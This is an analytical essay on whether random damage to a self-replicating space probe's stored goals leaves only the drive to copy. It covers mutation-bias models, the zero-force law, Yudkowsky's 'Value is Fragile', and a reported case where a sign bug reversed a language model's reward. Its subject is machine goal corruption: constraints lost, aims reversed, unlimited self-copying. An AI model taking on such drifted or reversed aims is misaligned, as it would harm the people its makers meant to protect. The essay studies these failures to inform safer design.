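# Does random damage to a self-copying machine's goals leave only the drive to copy?

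## The argument and where it comes from

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, mines the asteroids and comets there, and builds copies of itself, which fly on to further stars. Nobody has built one. Physicists and astronomers have argued about them for decades, because a civilisation that launched a single probe could in principle reach every star in the galaxy, and because the same copying would multiply any fault in the probe's instructions.

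Suppose the makers of such a probe store three orders in its memory: explore each system and report home; leave inhabited worlds alone; build two copies, then stop. A cosmic ray erases the limit in the third order but leaves the onboard factory and its blueprints working. At the next star, the probe builds three copies instead of two. All three carry the damaged order because the factory copies the memory as it is.

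The three orders are the probe's value specification, the stored information, in any form, that determines what a machine aims at. The order to spare inhabited worlds and the cap on copies are constraints, the parts of the specification that forbid or limit an action. The factory, the blueprints and the control software belong to the copying machinery, which is everything a machine needs to produce a working copy of itself. The cosmic ray caused goal corruption, an unintended change to the value specification resulting from copying errors, radiation or other random damage. If later hits also erased the orders to explore and to spare inhabited worlds, and the factory kept running, the probe would become a bare replicator, a machine that still copies itself after losing its other aims and its constraints.

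Two terms here come from biology. A mutation is a change in one machine's stored information that its copies inherit, such as the cosmic ray wiping out the cap. Selection is the change in a population's make-up that results when some variants leave more copies than others. It would occur if probes without a cap came to outnumber the rest because each built three copies instead of two.

### The argument in numbered steps

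1. Errors occur in storage or copying, and the copies inherit them.
2. Random errors delete a complex specification more easily than they build a new one.
3. The ability and the tendency to copy survive the deletion.
4. Mutants freed of their constraints persist, or spread at the expense of the others.
5. So the surviving machines drift toward bare copying, and not toward arbitrary coherent goals.

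Step (3) covers two ways a probe's line can end. The probe may keep a working factory but lose whatever starts it, or keep the drive to copy but lose a part that every working copy needs. Step (5) makes a prediction and also rules out a galaxy full of probes that pursue some elaborate new purpose nobody gave them.

### Why (2) and (4) are separate claims

Premise (2) concerns mutation bias, the tendency of random changes to go one way more often than another before any selection. Premise (4) concerns selection. A small calculation with made-up error rates illustrates the difference.

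Suppose each probe builds its copies and then shuts down, and one copy in a thousand loses its cap. Assume at first that losing the cap doesn't change how many copies a probe makes, because each star has material for only two, so selection plays no part. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial on the debate over such machines, cites an estimate that 24 generations could colonise the galaxy. After 24 generations, 2.4 per cent of these probes lack the cap. If random damage restores a lost cap in only one copy in a million, mutation bias alone keeps reducing the share of probes with a cap for thousands of generations, until it is roughly one in a thousand.

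If material were plentiful, a probe without a cap might build three copies while the others built two. With the same error rate and number of generations (24), about 97 per cent of the probes would then lack the cap.

Selection also works without the bias. Suppose errors raise the cap from two to three as often as they lower it from two to one. The three-copy probes still take over, because each makes three copies per generation instead of two. But they still explore and spare inhabited worlds. Selection for more copies removes an aim only if pursuing it reduces the number of copies. Premise (4) alone could therefore produce fast copiers with the rest of their orders intact, while premise (2) alone produces a decay so slow that it would barely show in a short expansion. Reaching (5) requires both premises, or some reason to think that pursuing any aim other than copying reduces the number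 of copies.

Selection can also act against the mutants. A probe that has lost the order to spare inhabited worlds might fly into a system whose inhabitants shoot it down. Premise (2) would then be true of that order, but premise (4) would be false.

### From Tipler's probes to the cancer comparison

The idea of a self-copying spacecraft is older than the worry about damage to its goals. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, traces the idea to J. D. Bernal in 1929. In 1974, Michael Arbib proposed machines that would copy themselves each time they travelled a fixed distance, so that a sphere of them could spread outward from the home planet without thinning.

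In 1980 the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler built an argument on self-copying space probes. Each probe would carry a universal constructor, a machine able to make any device, itself included, "given the construction materials and a construction program" (quoted in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?*). The mathematician John von Neumann had already shown that such a machine was possible in theory, and writers often call the spacecraft "von Neumann probes". A few launches would be enough, because the copies would cost the makers nothing more. Tipler put the time needed to fill the galaxy at 300 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). Since no probe has turned up in the Solar System, he concluded that no other species capable of sending one exists.

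Tipler's original paper conceded that the machines might mutate, or behave or reproduce in unintended ways, as Wiley (2011) notes in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. Readers raised the problem too, after *Physics Today* ran a short version of the argument in April 1981. In one of the replies the magazine printed in March 1982, under the heading *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford wrote that no template can guarantee an exact copy and that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines. He said a prudent society would keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is a little over three light years). But if the probe itself stores that limit, cosmic rays can damage it like anything else in memory.

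Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj wrote to the magazine with a more specific prediction. They argued that probes must carry some means of recognising one another, or they will treat each other as a rich and convenient source of raw material. They thought the only real question was how long that mechanism would last.

The best-known reply came in 1983 from the astronomer Carl Sagan and his co-author William Newman, in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. They held that no sensible civilisation would build self-copying probes, so the absence of probes is not evidence that civilisations are absent. Later writers give two different accounts of their reason. In Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), the danger is unchecked spread. The probes would consume a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw material and endanger their makers, and Sagan and Newman assumed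 a much higher rate of copying than Tipler had. This danger does not depend on damage, because a probe working exactly as designed would do the same harm if its design set no limit on copying. In Wiley's account, which is the only one that bears on the argument about damaged goals, the reason is mutation. Damage might allow and motivate the probes to wipe out the homeworld, or to exceed any reasonable limit on their reproduction and become a "technological cancer" that turns all the matter in the galaxy into more probes.

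The word "cancer" has changed meaning in the same way. Centauri Dreams traces it to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who in 1964 wrote of a "cancer of purposeless technological exploitation" that astronomers should be able to see from afar. The phrase describes technology that grows without a purpose and doesn't mention copying errors. In 1983 Robert Freitas, who designed self-replicating probes, used "cancer-like" for rapacious civilisations that would be easy to observe. By 2013, in Nicholson and Forgan's *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, the comparison was about mutation, with a damaged probe that no longer shares the goals of a healthy one and fills the galaxy with malignant copies. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, takes the comparison literally enough to borrow a copy counter from living cells.

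A tumour cell has lost the limits on its division but kept the ability to divide, so the comparison fits premises (3) and (4) well. Wiley also draws a counter-argument from it. He reasons that a galactic expansion would involve few copying events compared with the number of cell divisions in a human body, and bodies suppress most cancers. Even without any help from engineers, he puts the risk of a galaxy-wide runaway at about one hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. That estimate assumes the failure rate of bodies, whose defences natural selection has refined over a very long time, and a designer would have to match those defences before the number applied. The estimate also covers only how often a runaway would start, and what followed could differ from cancer, because a tumour usually dies with its host, whereas a runaway line of probes has no host to kill.

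### Who holds which premise

None of these writers states the whole argument. Different writers give different parts of it, and most of them were instead trying to explain why we see no probes.

Premise (1) has the most support. Benford asserts it, and so does the science-fiction writer Poul Anderson. Centauri Dreams' *Poul Anderson’s Answer to Fermi* (2010) quotes him as saying that quantum mechanics alone guarantees that the programs will gradually decay. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, derives the premise from the finite accuracy of any machine's components. He also argues on economic grounds that the makers would not spend enough to prevent errors indefinitely, because they live finite lives, have other uses for their resources, and prefer results soon.

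The objections to this argument come from engineering. Nicholson and Forgan point out that biological evolution has no foresight, while a self-replicating machine would be carefully designed. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) goes further and argues that protecting the integrity of the probe's stored "genetic" information would prevent errors from accumulating at all. If that is right, the argument fails at its first step. But the protection would have to cover the machine's values as well as its blueprints, and work in every copy, because a single uncorrected error in the cap on copying would start a new line of machines that inherit the error.

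Premise (2) gives the argument its distinctive conclusion, but it has the least precedent of the premises. Nobody in this literature argues for it in the form the argument needs. The Nadjs come closest, predicting the loss of a particular constraint and adding that more elaborate information systems take more energy to maintain. Anderson refers to an "unfavourable majority" of mutations, but a mutation can be unfavourable without being a deletion. Neither the Nadjs nor Anderson compares how often chance erases an aim with how often it creates one.

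The writers disagree about premise (3). Wiley's "technological cancer" assumes it, since a probe must keep copying to overrun anything. Anderson and Kowald deny it. Anderson expected errors to accumulate "until ultimately every machine is useless" and every line is extinct. Kowald uses the same kind of runaway error to explain why the Solar System is empty of probes. Each civilisation would have only a small sphere of probes around it, and the lines would have died out beyond that.

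Anderson's forecast depends on his assumption that no natural selection weeds out the bad copies. That assumption looks wrong for the copying machinery, because a probe that cannot copy itself cannot pass on its fault. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* makes the related point that the expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. Anderson may well be right about the order to explore, since a probe that has lost that order can still copy itself as well as before. Selection therefore automatically removes only the faults that impair copying. This is the best reason in the literature for taking premise (3) seriously, though it fails if errors are so frequent that hardly any copy works.

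For premise (4), the Nadjs argue that a probe has a motive to dismantle its neighbours because it can get materials from them with little effort. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) models this idea mathematically, with mutant "predator" probes that out-compete the originals.

### The rival view: damage may lead anywhere

Benford's letter contains the main alternative to step (5). He wrote that damaged machines might change their motivations. They might compete with their makers for raw material in other systems, or one might come home with "an irrational aggression and a suicidal plan" to destroy the biosphere. "Anything could happen," he wrote. A reader's comment under the 2026 Centauri Dreams article makes a similar claim, that the probes will eventually turn into something totally unlike what anyone intended, however carefully their designers program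 them to be benign. *More Recent Developments* supplies a mechanism by which machines that evolve without a fixed end point might come to act on their own goals, beyond any that their designers set.

Some of Benford's examples require more luck than others. A probe can become a rival for raw material just by losing the instruction that kept it away from certain systems. To carry out a plan against the home planet, it must still be able to navigate, know where home is, and hold to an aim that no one wrote into it. If premise (2) is true, chance should produce probes that compete for raw material far more often than probes that attack home. Wiley's account of Sagan and Newman mentions both attack on the homeworld and limitless copying, without suggesting that either is likelier.

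Commenting on the 2012 Centauri Dreams article, another reader asked whether anyone had written a story in which a malevolent civilisation sends out self-copying warships and each fleet evolves on the way into something benevolent or indifferent. A warship becomes indifferent when it loses its order to attack. To become benevolent, it must acquire a concern for the people it meets, which random damage would have to write or assemble from parts already in memory. On Benford's view either fleet might arrive, but the argument in numbered steps implies that the fleet would be indifferent and still building ships.

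On the rival view, however, random damage could give a probe a new purpose by altering one it already has. A probe that spares inhabited worlds must already be able to recognise them, so one small error that turned "avoid" into "approach" would redirect the complex machinery it uses to do so. Settling how often random damage redirects an aim in this way, and how often it simply erases one, would take a calculation that neither Benford nor his opponents attempted.

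## Why random changes break a specification more often than they write one

The easier half of that calculation compares the chance of losing a specification with the chance of getting it back. Suppose the specification takes up C bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1), every bit matters, and each copying gets any given bit wrong with probability u. All C bits are copied correctly with probability (1−u)^C, so a copy loses the specification with probability 1−(1−u)^C, which is very close to uC when uC is small. A later copying undoes a given error only if it gets the same bit wrong again, which happens with probability u.

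Let C be 100,000 bits, roughly a 2,000-word document in plain text, and let u, the error rate per bit, be one in a billion. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, a paper on keeping self-copying Moon machines from evolving, Ellery and Eiben call that rate routinely achievable in space systems. About one copy in 10,000 then loses the specification. A copy with one wrong bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing on the correct specification, so loss is 100,000 times as likely as repair.

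That ratio comes from C and hardly depends on u. At one error in a million bits, which Ellery and Eiben give as typical of spacecraft communications, nearly one copy in ten would lose the specification. At one in a hundred million, their figure for human DNA, one copy in a thousand would lose it, and at the 10^-15 they would like to reach, one in ten billion. In every case, an error in any of 100,000 bits breaks the specification, while only a change to one particular bit repairs it. Better hardware and error-correcting codes slow the loss a great deal, but they don't make repair more likely than loss.

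### A model with two states

The standard population-genetics model of a gene that mutates back and forth between two versions also fits the probes, if the two versions are "intact" and "damaged". Let a be the chance that an intact machine's copy comes out damaged, and b the chance that a damaged machine's copy comes out intact. If a share p of the machines is intact in one generation, the share in the next is p(1−a) + (1−p)b. The share stops changing when losses equal repairs, at p = b/(a+b), which the teaching site popgenejs derives for genes. If a is 1 in 10,000 and b is 1 in a billion, about 1 in 100,000 machines is intact in the long run. *Important Properties of Two-Locus Model*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, gives b/(a+b) as the model's only equilibrium, so a population can't stay all intact or all damaged while errors run both ways.

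Twenty-four generations might be enough to colonise the galaxy, and by then 0.24 per cent of the machines would be damaged. Half would be damaged after about 6,900 generations, and the damaged share would level off only after more than 100,000.

The model fails by 115,000 generations because it assumes that a single random error could repair any damaged machine. A line of machines picks up an error about once in 10,000 copyings, so by then the average line carries eleven or twelve, and chance would have to reverse them all. If each bit is tracked separately, the intact share falls below 1 in 100,000 at about that time and keeps falling toward 2^-100,000, its value when every bit is as likely to be wrong as right. So 1 in 100,000 is far too high as a long-run figure for bit errors.

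Other models leave out repair. In the infinite-sites model, every mutation is new and none reverses an older one. Teaching slides from the University of Washington list this model, along with models that allow a fixed number of versions, under the heading "False but useful". According to *Quasispecies Made Simple*, random events eventually eliminate the intact type if the population is finite and nothing reverses the damage. For a fleet of a few thousand probes, the choice of model makes little difference, since 1 in 100,000 of a few thousand is less than one probe.

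A more serious objection is that b may be too small. A second change can make a broken instruction work again by compensating for the first, without reversing it. *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply* models how compensating mutations, which are very common, compete with exact reversals, which are rare, in bacteria. If 50 different single-bit changes would each make a damaged specification work again, b rises to 50 in a billion and the long-run share of working specifications rises to 1 in 2,000. The bias toward loss is still heavy, but its size now depends on how many ways there are to repair the damage, which can't be calculated from C alone.

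### The chance of writing a new goal

In this model, a probe is "damaged" if it differs from the original in any way. That includes a probe whose order to spare inhabited worlds has become an order to seek them out, as well as a probe that has lost the order entirely. The calculation therefore gives good reason to think that the makers' aims will not last if nothing protects them. But the drift toward bare copying in step (5) of the argument also requires that no other aims replace them, and the calculation gives no reason to expect that.

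If a goal takes k bits to state, k random bits will spell it out with probability 2^-k. For a goal of only 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, that probability is less than one in 10^30. By this estimate alone, new goals would seem never to appear.

But 2^-k is the chance of hitting one goal chosen in advance, while Benford's warning that "anything could happen" was about hitting any goal. That chance is N/2^k, where N is the number of k-bit strings that the machine would act on as a coherent aim. Nobody knows N, and it depends on how the control software reads the memory, as two ways of storing an order show.

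Suppose the cap on copies is stored as an eight-bit number, so that two is 00000010. All 256 possible strings are valid limits. Flipping a single bit changes the two to 0, 3, 6, 10, 18, 34, 66 or 130. Random bit flips in the number can therefore change the limit but never delete it, and because two is near the bottom of the range, seven of the eight possible single-bit changes raise it.

If the order to spare inhabited worlds is instead written in English, in the standard seven-bit character code, the word "spare" takes up 35 bits. Of the 35 possible single-bit flips, five only capitalize a letter and two produce other common words, "stare" and "spire". The remaining 28 produce no common word, and software that needed the verb could not carry out the order. Random damage therefore usually leaves no working order in the sentence, although the same rate of damage always leaves one in the number.

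Even if N were known, the 2^-k figure would have another fault. It assumes that the machine starts from random bits, but a specification with one error still has 99,999 of its 100,000 bits as the makers wrote them. Turning "avoid" into "approach" may take a single flip, and the chance of a particular flip is one in a billion, far higher than the chance of writing the whole specification from scratch.

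When damage is small, the outcome depends on q, the share of single-bit changes that lead to a different working goal. If q were 1 per cent, about 99 of every million copies would have a broken specification and one would have a new goal. New goals would be a hundred times rarer than breakages, as premise (2) implies, but a thousand times more common than exact repairs. A galaxy with enough probes for repairs to be a concern would have many more probes with new goals.

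The two-state model can account for this if its states are "has a working goal" and "has no working goal". Machines lose a working goal at rate uC(1−q) and regain one at rate um, where m is the number of single-bit changes that would turn a broken specification into any working one, not just the original. The u cancels, so the long-run share of machines with a working goal is m/(m + C(1−q)). If q is 1 per cent, that share is about 1 in 99,000 when m is 1, 1 per cent when m is 1,000, and half when m is 99,000.

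Premise (2) therefore holds when m is much smaller than C(1−q). This is plausible for orders written in something like a language, where most changes produce nonsense and few turn nonsense back into sense. It becomes more plausible as errors accumulate, because a specification with ten garbled passages is rarely one bit away from making sense, so m shrinks. For orders written as plain numbers, q is 1, so the premise is false however long the damage continues.

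The comparison with random bits does eventually become accurate. At one error per billion bits copied, a bit takes about half a billion generations to lose most of its connection with its original value. Once every bit has done so, the share of machines with a working goal is N/2^C. But that figure doesn't apply to probes that cross a galaxy in a few dozen generations.

### Flips, deletions, insertions and duplications

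So far every error has been a flipped bit, but a stretch of stored information can also be lost, added, duplicated or reversed, and some of these errors are much easier to undo than others. Ezawa, Landan and Graur (2013), in *Detecting negative selection on recurrent mutations using gene genealogy*, use the two-state model for places in a genome where the same mutation keeps recurring. In their simulations the back rate ranges from zero to three times the forward rate. Where a given kind of error falls in that range depends on how many ways there are to undo it. The table gives a rough count of those ways and the resulting value of b/(a+b), assuming that each way is as likely as the original error.

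| Error at one place | What undoes it | Ratio of repair to loss (b/a) | Long-run intact share at that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | The same bit flips again | 1 | Half |
| Deletion | Usually nothing | 0 | None |
| Inversion | The same stretch turns round again | About 1 | About half |
| Duplication | Either copy disappears | About 2 | About two-thirds |

Flips have no bias toward loss at a single place. They are biased overall only because a long specification has many places that must all be right at once. Deletions are biased toward loss even at a single place, while duplications there are biased toward repair, because removing either of the two identical stretches restores the original.

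Deletion is also the case where 2^-k properly applies. Once k bits are deleted, the rest of the memory may hold no trace of them, and a random insertion of k bits at the right spot has a 2^-k chance of restoring them. For 20 bits, that is about one in a million. The odds are much better if another copy survives elsewhere and the machine can copy from it.

Small deletions and insertions can damage far more than the bits they touch. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and as Ellery and Eiben note, adding or removing one letter shifts the reading frame, so every later group is wrong. Text in a computer's memory has the same weakness if the software finds each character by counting off eight bits at a time from the beginning. One missing bit then garbles everything after it, which is half the document on average, while a flipped bit garbles only one character. A second error of the opposite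 kind would restore the text after it, but the passage between the two errors would stay garbled. A designer can limit the harm by marking where each instruction starts, or by giving each bit a fixed address so that errors can overwrite bits but can't shift them.

A duplication, by contrast, removes nothing. A probe with two copies of the order to build two more probes might carry it out twice and build four, or it might never reach the second copy if the first ends with "then stop". One copy can also keep the old aim while errors alter the other, so duplication is the most likely way for random damage to add an aim without removing one. The software must still be able to interpret the altered copy, however, so the chance of adding an aim this way also depends on the unknown shares q and m.

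In a redundant code, some changes have no effect, so the starting assumption that every bit matters no longer holds. In the genetic code, 64 three-letter groups stand for only 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Ellery and Eiben give the example of serine, which can be written as UC followed by any letter, while tryptophan can be written only as UGG. Changing the third letter of one of these serine groups therefore does nothing, but any change to UGG alters the protein or cuts it short. If half the bits of a specification could change without effect, the loss rate in the worked example would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

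How a machine uses its instructions matters as much as the spare room in the code. According to Ellery and Eiben, instructions that direct a process of growth tolerate mutations, while direct descriptions of the finished machine are brittle. They suggest that engineers could make a self-copier so brittle that any mutation would stop it working. Making only the value specification this brittle would reduce q to zero and make premise (2) as true as it could be. But if the whole machine were this brittle, mutants could not copy themselves, so there would be no bare replicators.

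### The zero-force evolutionary law

A well-known principle in biology, that random variation makes things more complex without any help from selection, seems to contradict premise (2) outright. The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon state it in two forms in *The Zero-Force Evolutionary Law* (2010). In the special form, any system with variation and heredity becomes more diverse and more complex on average when no selection, other force or constraint acts on its diversity or complexity. In the general form, this tendency is always present, though selection or constraints may cancel its effect or produce a decrease instead.

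McShea and Brandon illustrate the law with a new picket fence whose pickets are identical. Pollen stains one picket, an animal chips the paint on another, and the foot of a third goes mouldy and crumbles. As accidents accumulate, the pickets become less and less alike. In the law, complexity means only the number of different kinds of part or the amount of difference between parts, so the fence has become more complex. McShea and Brandon call this "pure complexity". They say that useless and even harmful differences count toward it, and that it has nothing to do with how well a thing works or with the length of its shortest description.

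That definition removes the contradiction. Suppose a probe keeps ten identical backups of the order to spare inhabited worlds. If random errors strike each backup in a different place, the probe ends up with ten different strings, none of which its software can read. Pure complexity has risen from one kind of part to ten, but the probe no longer has a working order. The crumbling picket likewise adds variety to the fence but no longer holds anything up. McShea makes the distinction himself on Duke University's *Complexity* page, where he offers "Complexity is easy. Simplicity is hard." as a slogan for the law and writes that selection is the only known source of function.

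Under this law, random bit flips usually make the stored text of a specification more complex, so it is inaccurate to state premise (2) loosely as "random damage makes a specification simpler." The shortest description of a damaged specification is often the original plus a list of errors, and locating one error among 100,000 bits takes about 17 more bits. Description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a given language, therefore tends to rise with each flip if the original had any order to lose. Only deletions reliably shorten the text. In the argument, "simple" has to refer to the aims the machine still acts on, which may be few even when its memory is disordered.

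Mutant fruit flies illustrate how much the two meanings can differ. Fleming and McShea (2013), in *Drosophila mutants suggest a strong drive toward complexity in evolution*, reviewed the published descriptions of 1,955 laboratory mutants, which were sheltered from most of the selection that wild flies face, and could score 916 of them. Among large parts such as legs, wings and eyes, mutants had gained a new kind of part 144 times and lost one 24 times. Among smaller parts such as bristles and leg segments, they had gained a new kind 119 times and lost one 55 times.

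Most of the gains in complexity were failures of symmetry or redundancy. If a mutation left some of a fly's six legs irregularly shortened, Fleming and McShea assumed that three legs had changed, each in its own way, and scored the fly as having four kinds of leg instead of one. That made the fly more complex by their measure, though few people would say the mutation had written a new specification. Almost all of the excess of gains over losses came from mutants that varied from fly to fly. When a mutation had the same effect in every fly that carried it, large parts showed 13 gains and 12 losses.

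The count may also miss many losses. Fleming and McShea set out the standard argument that mutations more often disrupt the steps by which a body builds its parts than create new steps, so that an early error can remove a whole set of organs at once. An embryo damaged that badly may die before anyone can describe it. They had no evidence on how often this happens and assumed that it did not bias the sample. That assumption is a problem when applying the count to the probes, because deletions that would kill a fly might leave a factory working perfectly if they struck only its goals.

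The philosophers Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012) challenge the law itself in *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*. They consider a population split evenly between two versions of a gene, with no selection or mutation. Chance alone will eventually leave only one version, so variety falls. McShea and Brandon had replied that the absence of mutation is itself a constraint, which puts the case outside the law. But they also class mutation as a force, so no population could be free of both forces and constraints, and the law would never apply. Barrett and colleagues argue that if the law instead assumes that mutation is present, it is false, because an evenly split population with very rare mutation still loses variety.

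They also show that the outcome depends on the starting point. Random changes tend to make similar things less alike, but may make very different things more alike. McShea, Wang and Brandon (2019), in *A Quantitative Formulation Of Biology's First Law*, later supplied equations for how likely differences are to increase and by how much. The criticism doesn't apply to the example of the ten backups, because backups start out identical.

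Constructive neutral evolution comes closer to a real exception to premise (2). This theory holds that useless parts accumulate by chance and that working parts then come to depend on them. *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate 'complexity space'* explains that the theory predicts a growing number of parts, whereas the zero-force law predicts growing differences between them. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* discusses both theories alongside a general bias toward simplicity, and finds no consensus on which mechanism made life's most complex forms more complex.

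Fleming and McShea describe a ring-shaped molecular machine in fungi that once had five parts of one type and one of another. A gene for one of the five duplicated, and random changes to the spare copy produced a third type that happened to fit between the other two. Further changes destroyed the first type's ability to attach to one side of the second, an ability it no longer used. After that, the ring could not form without all three types. This loss of function made the machine more complicated and was hard to reverse.

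The same could happen to a probe's orders. Suppose an error duplicates a passage containing orders to report home and to spare inhabited worlds. Later damage removes the reporting order from one copy and the sparing order from the other. The probe now needs both passages to do what one did before, so its memory is more complex but its aims are unchanged. In the fungi, selection then kept the third part because a cell without it could not build the ring. Selection would not protect the probe's two passages in this way if a probe that lost either one could still copy itself just as well.

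## What a partly deleted goal becomes

The share q in the loss calculation lumped together every change that leaves a machine with a working goal, whatever that goal may be. Following the damage to one small goal, written out in full, shows how different the results can be. Suppose a probe chooses between plans by adding up points, and its memory holds this scoring formula:

- 1 point for each new star system the probe surveys
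- minus 1,000 points for each inhabited world it harms
- 5 points for each working copy it builds
- minus 50 points for each copy beyond the second

The formula counts only the probe's own work, so the probe has no reason to build copies as helpers. With the formula intact, it builds two copies and spends the rest of its time surveying, because a third copy would lower its score by 45 points. The table lists six results of damage to the formula.

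| Damage to the formula | What the goal becomes | What the probe does |
|---|---|---|
| The fourth line disappears | The same values minus one element | Builds copies for as long as material lasts |
| In the first line, "system it surveys" turns into "asteroid it mines" | A coherent goal aimed at something else | Builds two copies, then mines one asteroid after another |
| In the second line, "minus" turns into "plus" | The reverse of part of the old goal | Looks for inhabited worlds and harms them |
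| All four lines disappear | No motive | Rates every plan at zero and has no reason to pick one |
| The points start to vary with the temperature of the memory | Incoherent behaviour | Begins plans and drops them half-finished |
| Every line but the third disappears | Copying as the only aim | Builds copies for as long as material lasts |

Losing only the limit can lead to the same behaviour as losing everything except the copying line. Without the limit, a copy scores five times as much as a survey, so if a copy takes less time than five surveys, the probe scores best by never surveying again. Its memory still contains three-quarters of the specification, including the aim of exploring, but that aim no longer affects what it does.

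### How far deletion alone goes

Ignoring selection, suppose damage has deleted each line of a stored formula independently with probability x. The probe copies without limit if the copying line survives and the limit is deleted, which has probability x(1−x). At x = 1 per cent, that is 0.99 per cent, so this outcome is common among the early results of damage. Leaving only the copying line requires three deletions and has probability x³(1−x), about one in a million at the same x.

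That second probability peaks at about 10.5 per cent, when x is 75 per cent. By then, 32 per cent of formulas have no lines left. With further damage the probability falls, because deletion removes the copying line as readily as the others. Mutation bias alone therefore eventually deletes the whole formula, including the copying line. Step (5) holds only if something protects that line, such as safer storage elsewhere in the machine or selection against probes that have stopped copying.

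### Losing one element

The best-known argument that losing a single value can matter a great deal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It would replay one highly refined experience until the end of time. A mind without the idea that good feelings should be about something real would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends, without doing either. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

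He claims that more than one kind of loss would be this damaging, but not that every kind would. In *In Praise of Boredom* he gives sympathy, boredom and consciousness as his top examples. He thinks losing any one of them would eliminate most of the expected value of the future.

These are claims about how much the outcome would be worth to people. The mind without boredom behaves very simply, but its value specification is almost as long as before, like that of the probe that has lost only its limit. None of Yudkowsky's three minds ends up copying itself. If human values were lost as a whole, he expects a universe tiled with paperclips, his example of a worthless aim. *Value is Fragile* therefore supports the claim that small losses can have large effects, but gives no reason to expect copying in particular.

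According to Yudkowsky, lost values tend to stay lost because once a value is gone, the machine no longer has a reason to restore it. The loss-and-repair calculation counted only chance repairs, but a machine could also repair itself on purpose. A probe that cares about inhabited worlds has a reason to check its order about them against a backup, and it loses that reason if it stops caring. A separate order to keep the memory intact would still give it a reason to check, for as long as that order survived.

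The effect of losing part of a goal depends on how far the machine can pursue the rest. At a star with material for only two copies, a probe that has lost its limit on copying behaves just like one that still has it. Yudkowsky's minds can use the whole universe, and some critics object that minds facing competition would need something like boredom to keep learning and stay ahead. He had already argued that efficient exploration need not look like human boredom, because most goal-pursuing machines would explore for a while and then repeat the best thing they had found. That reply is strongest for a machine in stable surroundings. A probe that keeps running out of ore has to keep looking for more, even if its order to explore has been deleted.

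### Reversing the goal

In one documented case, a programming mistake rather than random damage turned a goal into its opposite. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a language model, a program that continues a piece of text, to write in a positive tone. People rated sample continuations, and a second program learned from their ratings how much to reward the language model. A penalty kept the model's output close to natural language.

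While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon learned to write only such text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

The text stayed fluent because the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training still kept the model's output close to natural language. Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text. A competent reversal therefore depended on two changes that happened to fit together, and the case doesn't show how often random damage would produce such a pair. The model also had to learn its new behaviour over many rounds of reward, whereas a damaged probe that worked out its plans from a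 formula would act on a flipped sign at once.

Reversing a goal doesn't simplify it. The raters' instructions, written to prevent explicit text, determined what the faulty training would produce. A probe turned against inhabited worlds would likewise keep using its old way of recognising them.

How often random errors reverse a goal depends on the storage format. If each of the four numbers in the scoring formula takes up 32 bits, including one for the sign, then four of the 128 possible single-bit flips (about 3 per cent) reverse a line of the formula. Reversing the third line makes the probe avoid building copies, so its lineage ends. If the fourth is reversed, every copy beyond the second is worth 55 points.

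A deletion can reverse an order. If "do not harm inhabited worlds" loses four characters, the word "not" and a space, it becomes "do harm inhabited worlds", and the probe gains a destructive aim. This is a problem for premise (2), under which deletion only removes aims. Designers can reduce the risk by writing "spare inhabited worlds", since losing a word from that order leaves no instruction to attack.

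### New targets and incoherence

Damage most easily produces a coherent new goal when the machine refers to things by their address in memory. The probe's parts list presumably has an entry for bolts. If an error changes the address in the copying line so that it points to that entry, the probe earns five points for each bolt it makes. It would then turn whole asteroids into bolts, which is probably the closest a probe would come to Yudkowsky's paperclip example. The planning software, the mining equipment and the rest of the formula would still work, because only one address has changed. But the probe would no longer gain anything by copying itself, so the bolt-making may end with that one machine.

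Errors can make a probe behave incoherently even when its goals are still readable. Suppose the makers had stored their wishes as preferences between pairs of activities instead of as a formula, and errors left the probe preferring mining to flying, flying to surveying and surveying to mining. Each preference is clear, but whatever the probe is doing, it prefers one of the other activities, so it may keep switching until it runs out of fuel.

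There is no sharp line between an incoherent machine and one with a strange goal. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), an online post about whether AI systems tend to become more goal-directed, notes that even a strict rule-follower can be described as pursuing a somewhat contrived goal. Someone could likewise say that the circling probe's goal is to do exactly what it does. That description is as long as a log of the probe's actions and doesn't help us predict the next one, whereas "it wants bolts" is short and lets us predict what a probe will do at a star it has never visited.

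### Is "copy yourself" a simple goal?

Whether copying is the simplest aim a machine could have depends on what the machine already stores. Step (5) is appealing partly because copying sounds that simple. But if a machine had no information about its own design, its goal would have to include a blueprint of the entire probe, including its factory. If that blueprint takes up most of a trillion-bit memory, a goal that contains it does too.

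A probe that already holds its blueprint needs only the address where the blueprint begins and an instruction to build from it. An address in a trillion-bit memory takes 40 bits, and an instruction such as "build" might take eight more, so the order to copy could fit into 48 bits. A standard theorem shows that the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same thing in two general-purpose languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them. This limit is little help here, because the translator may have to contain the blueprint.

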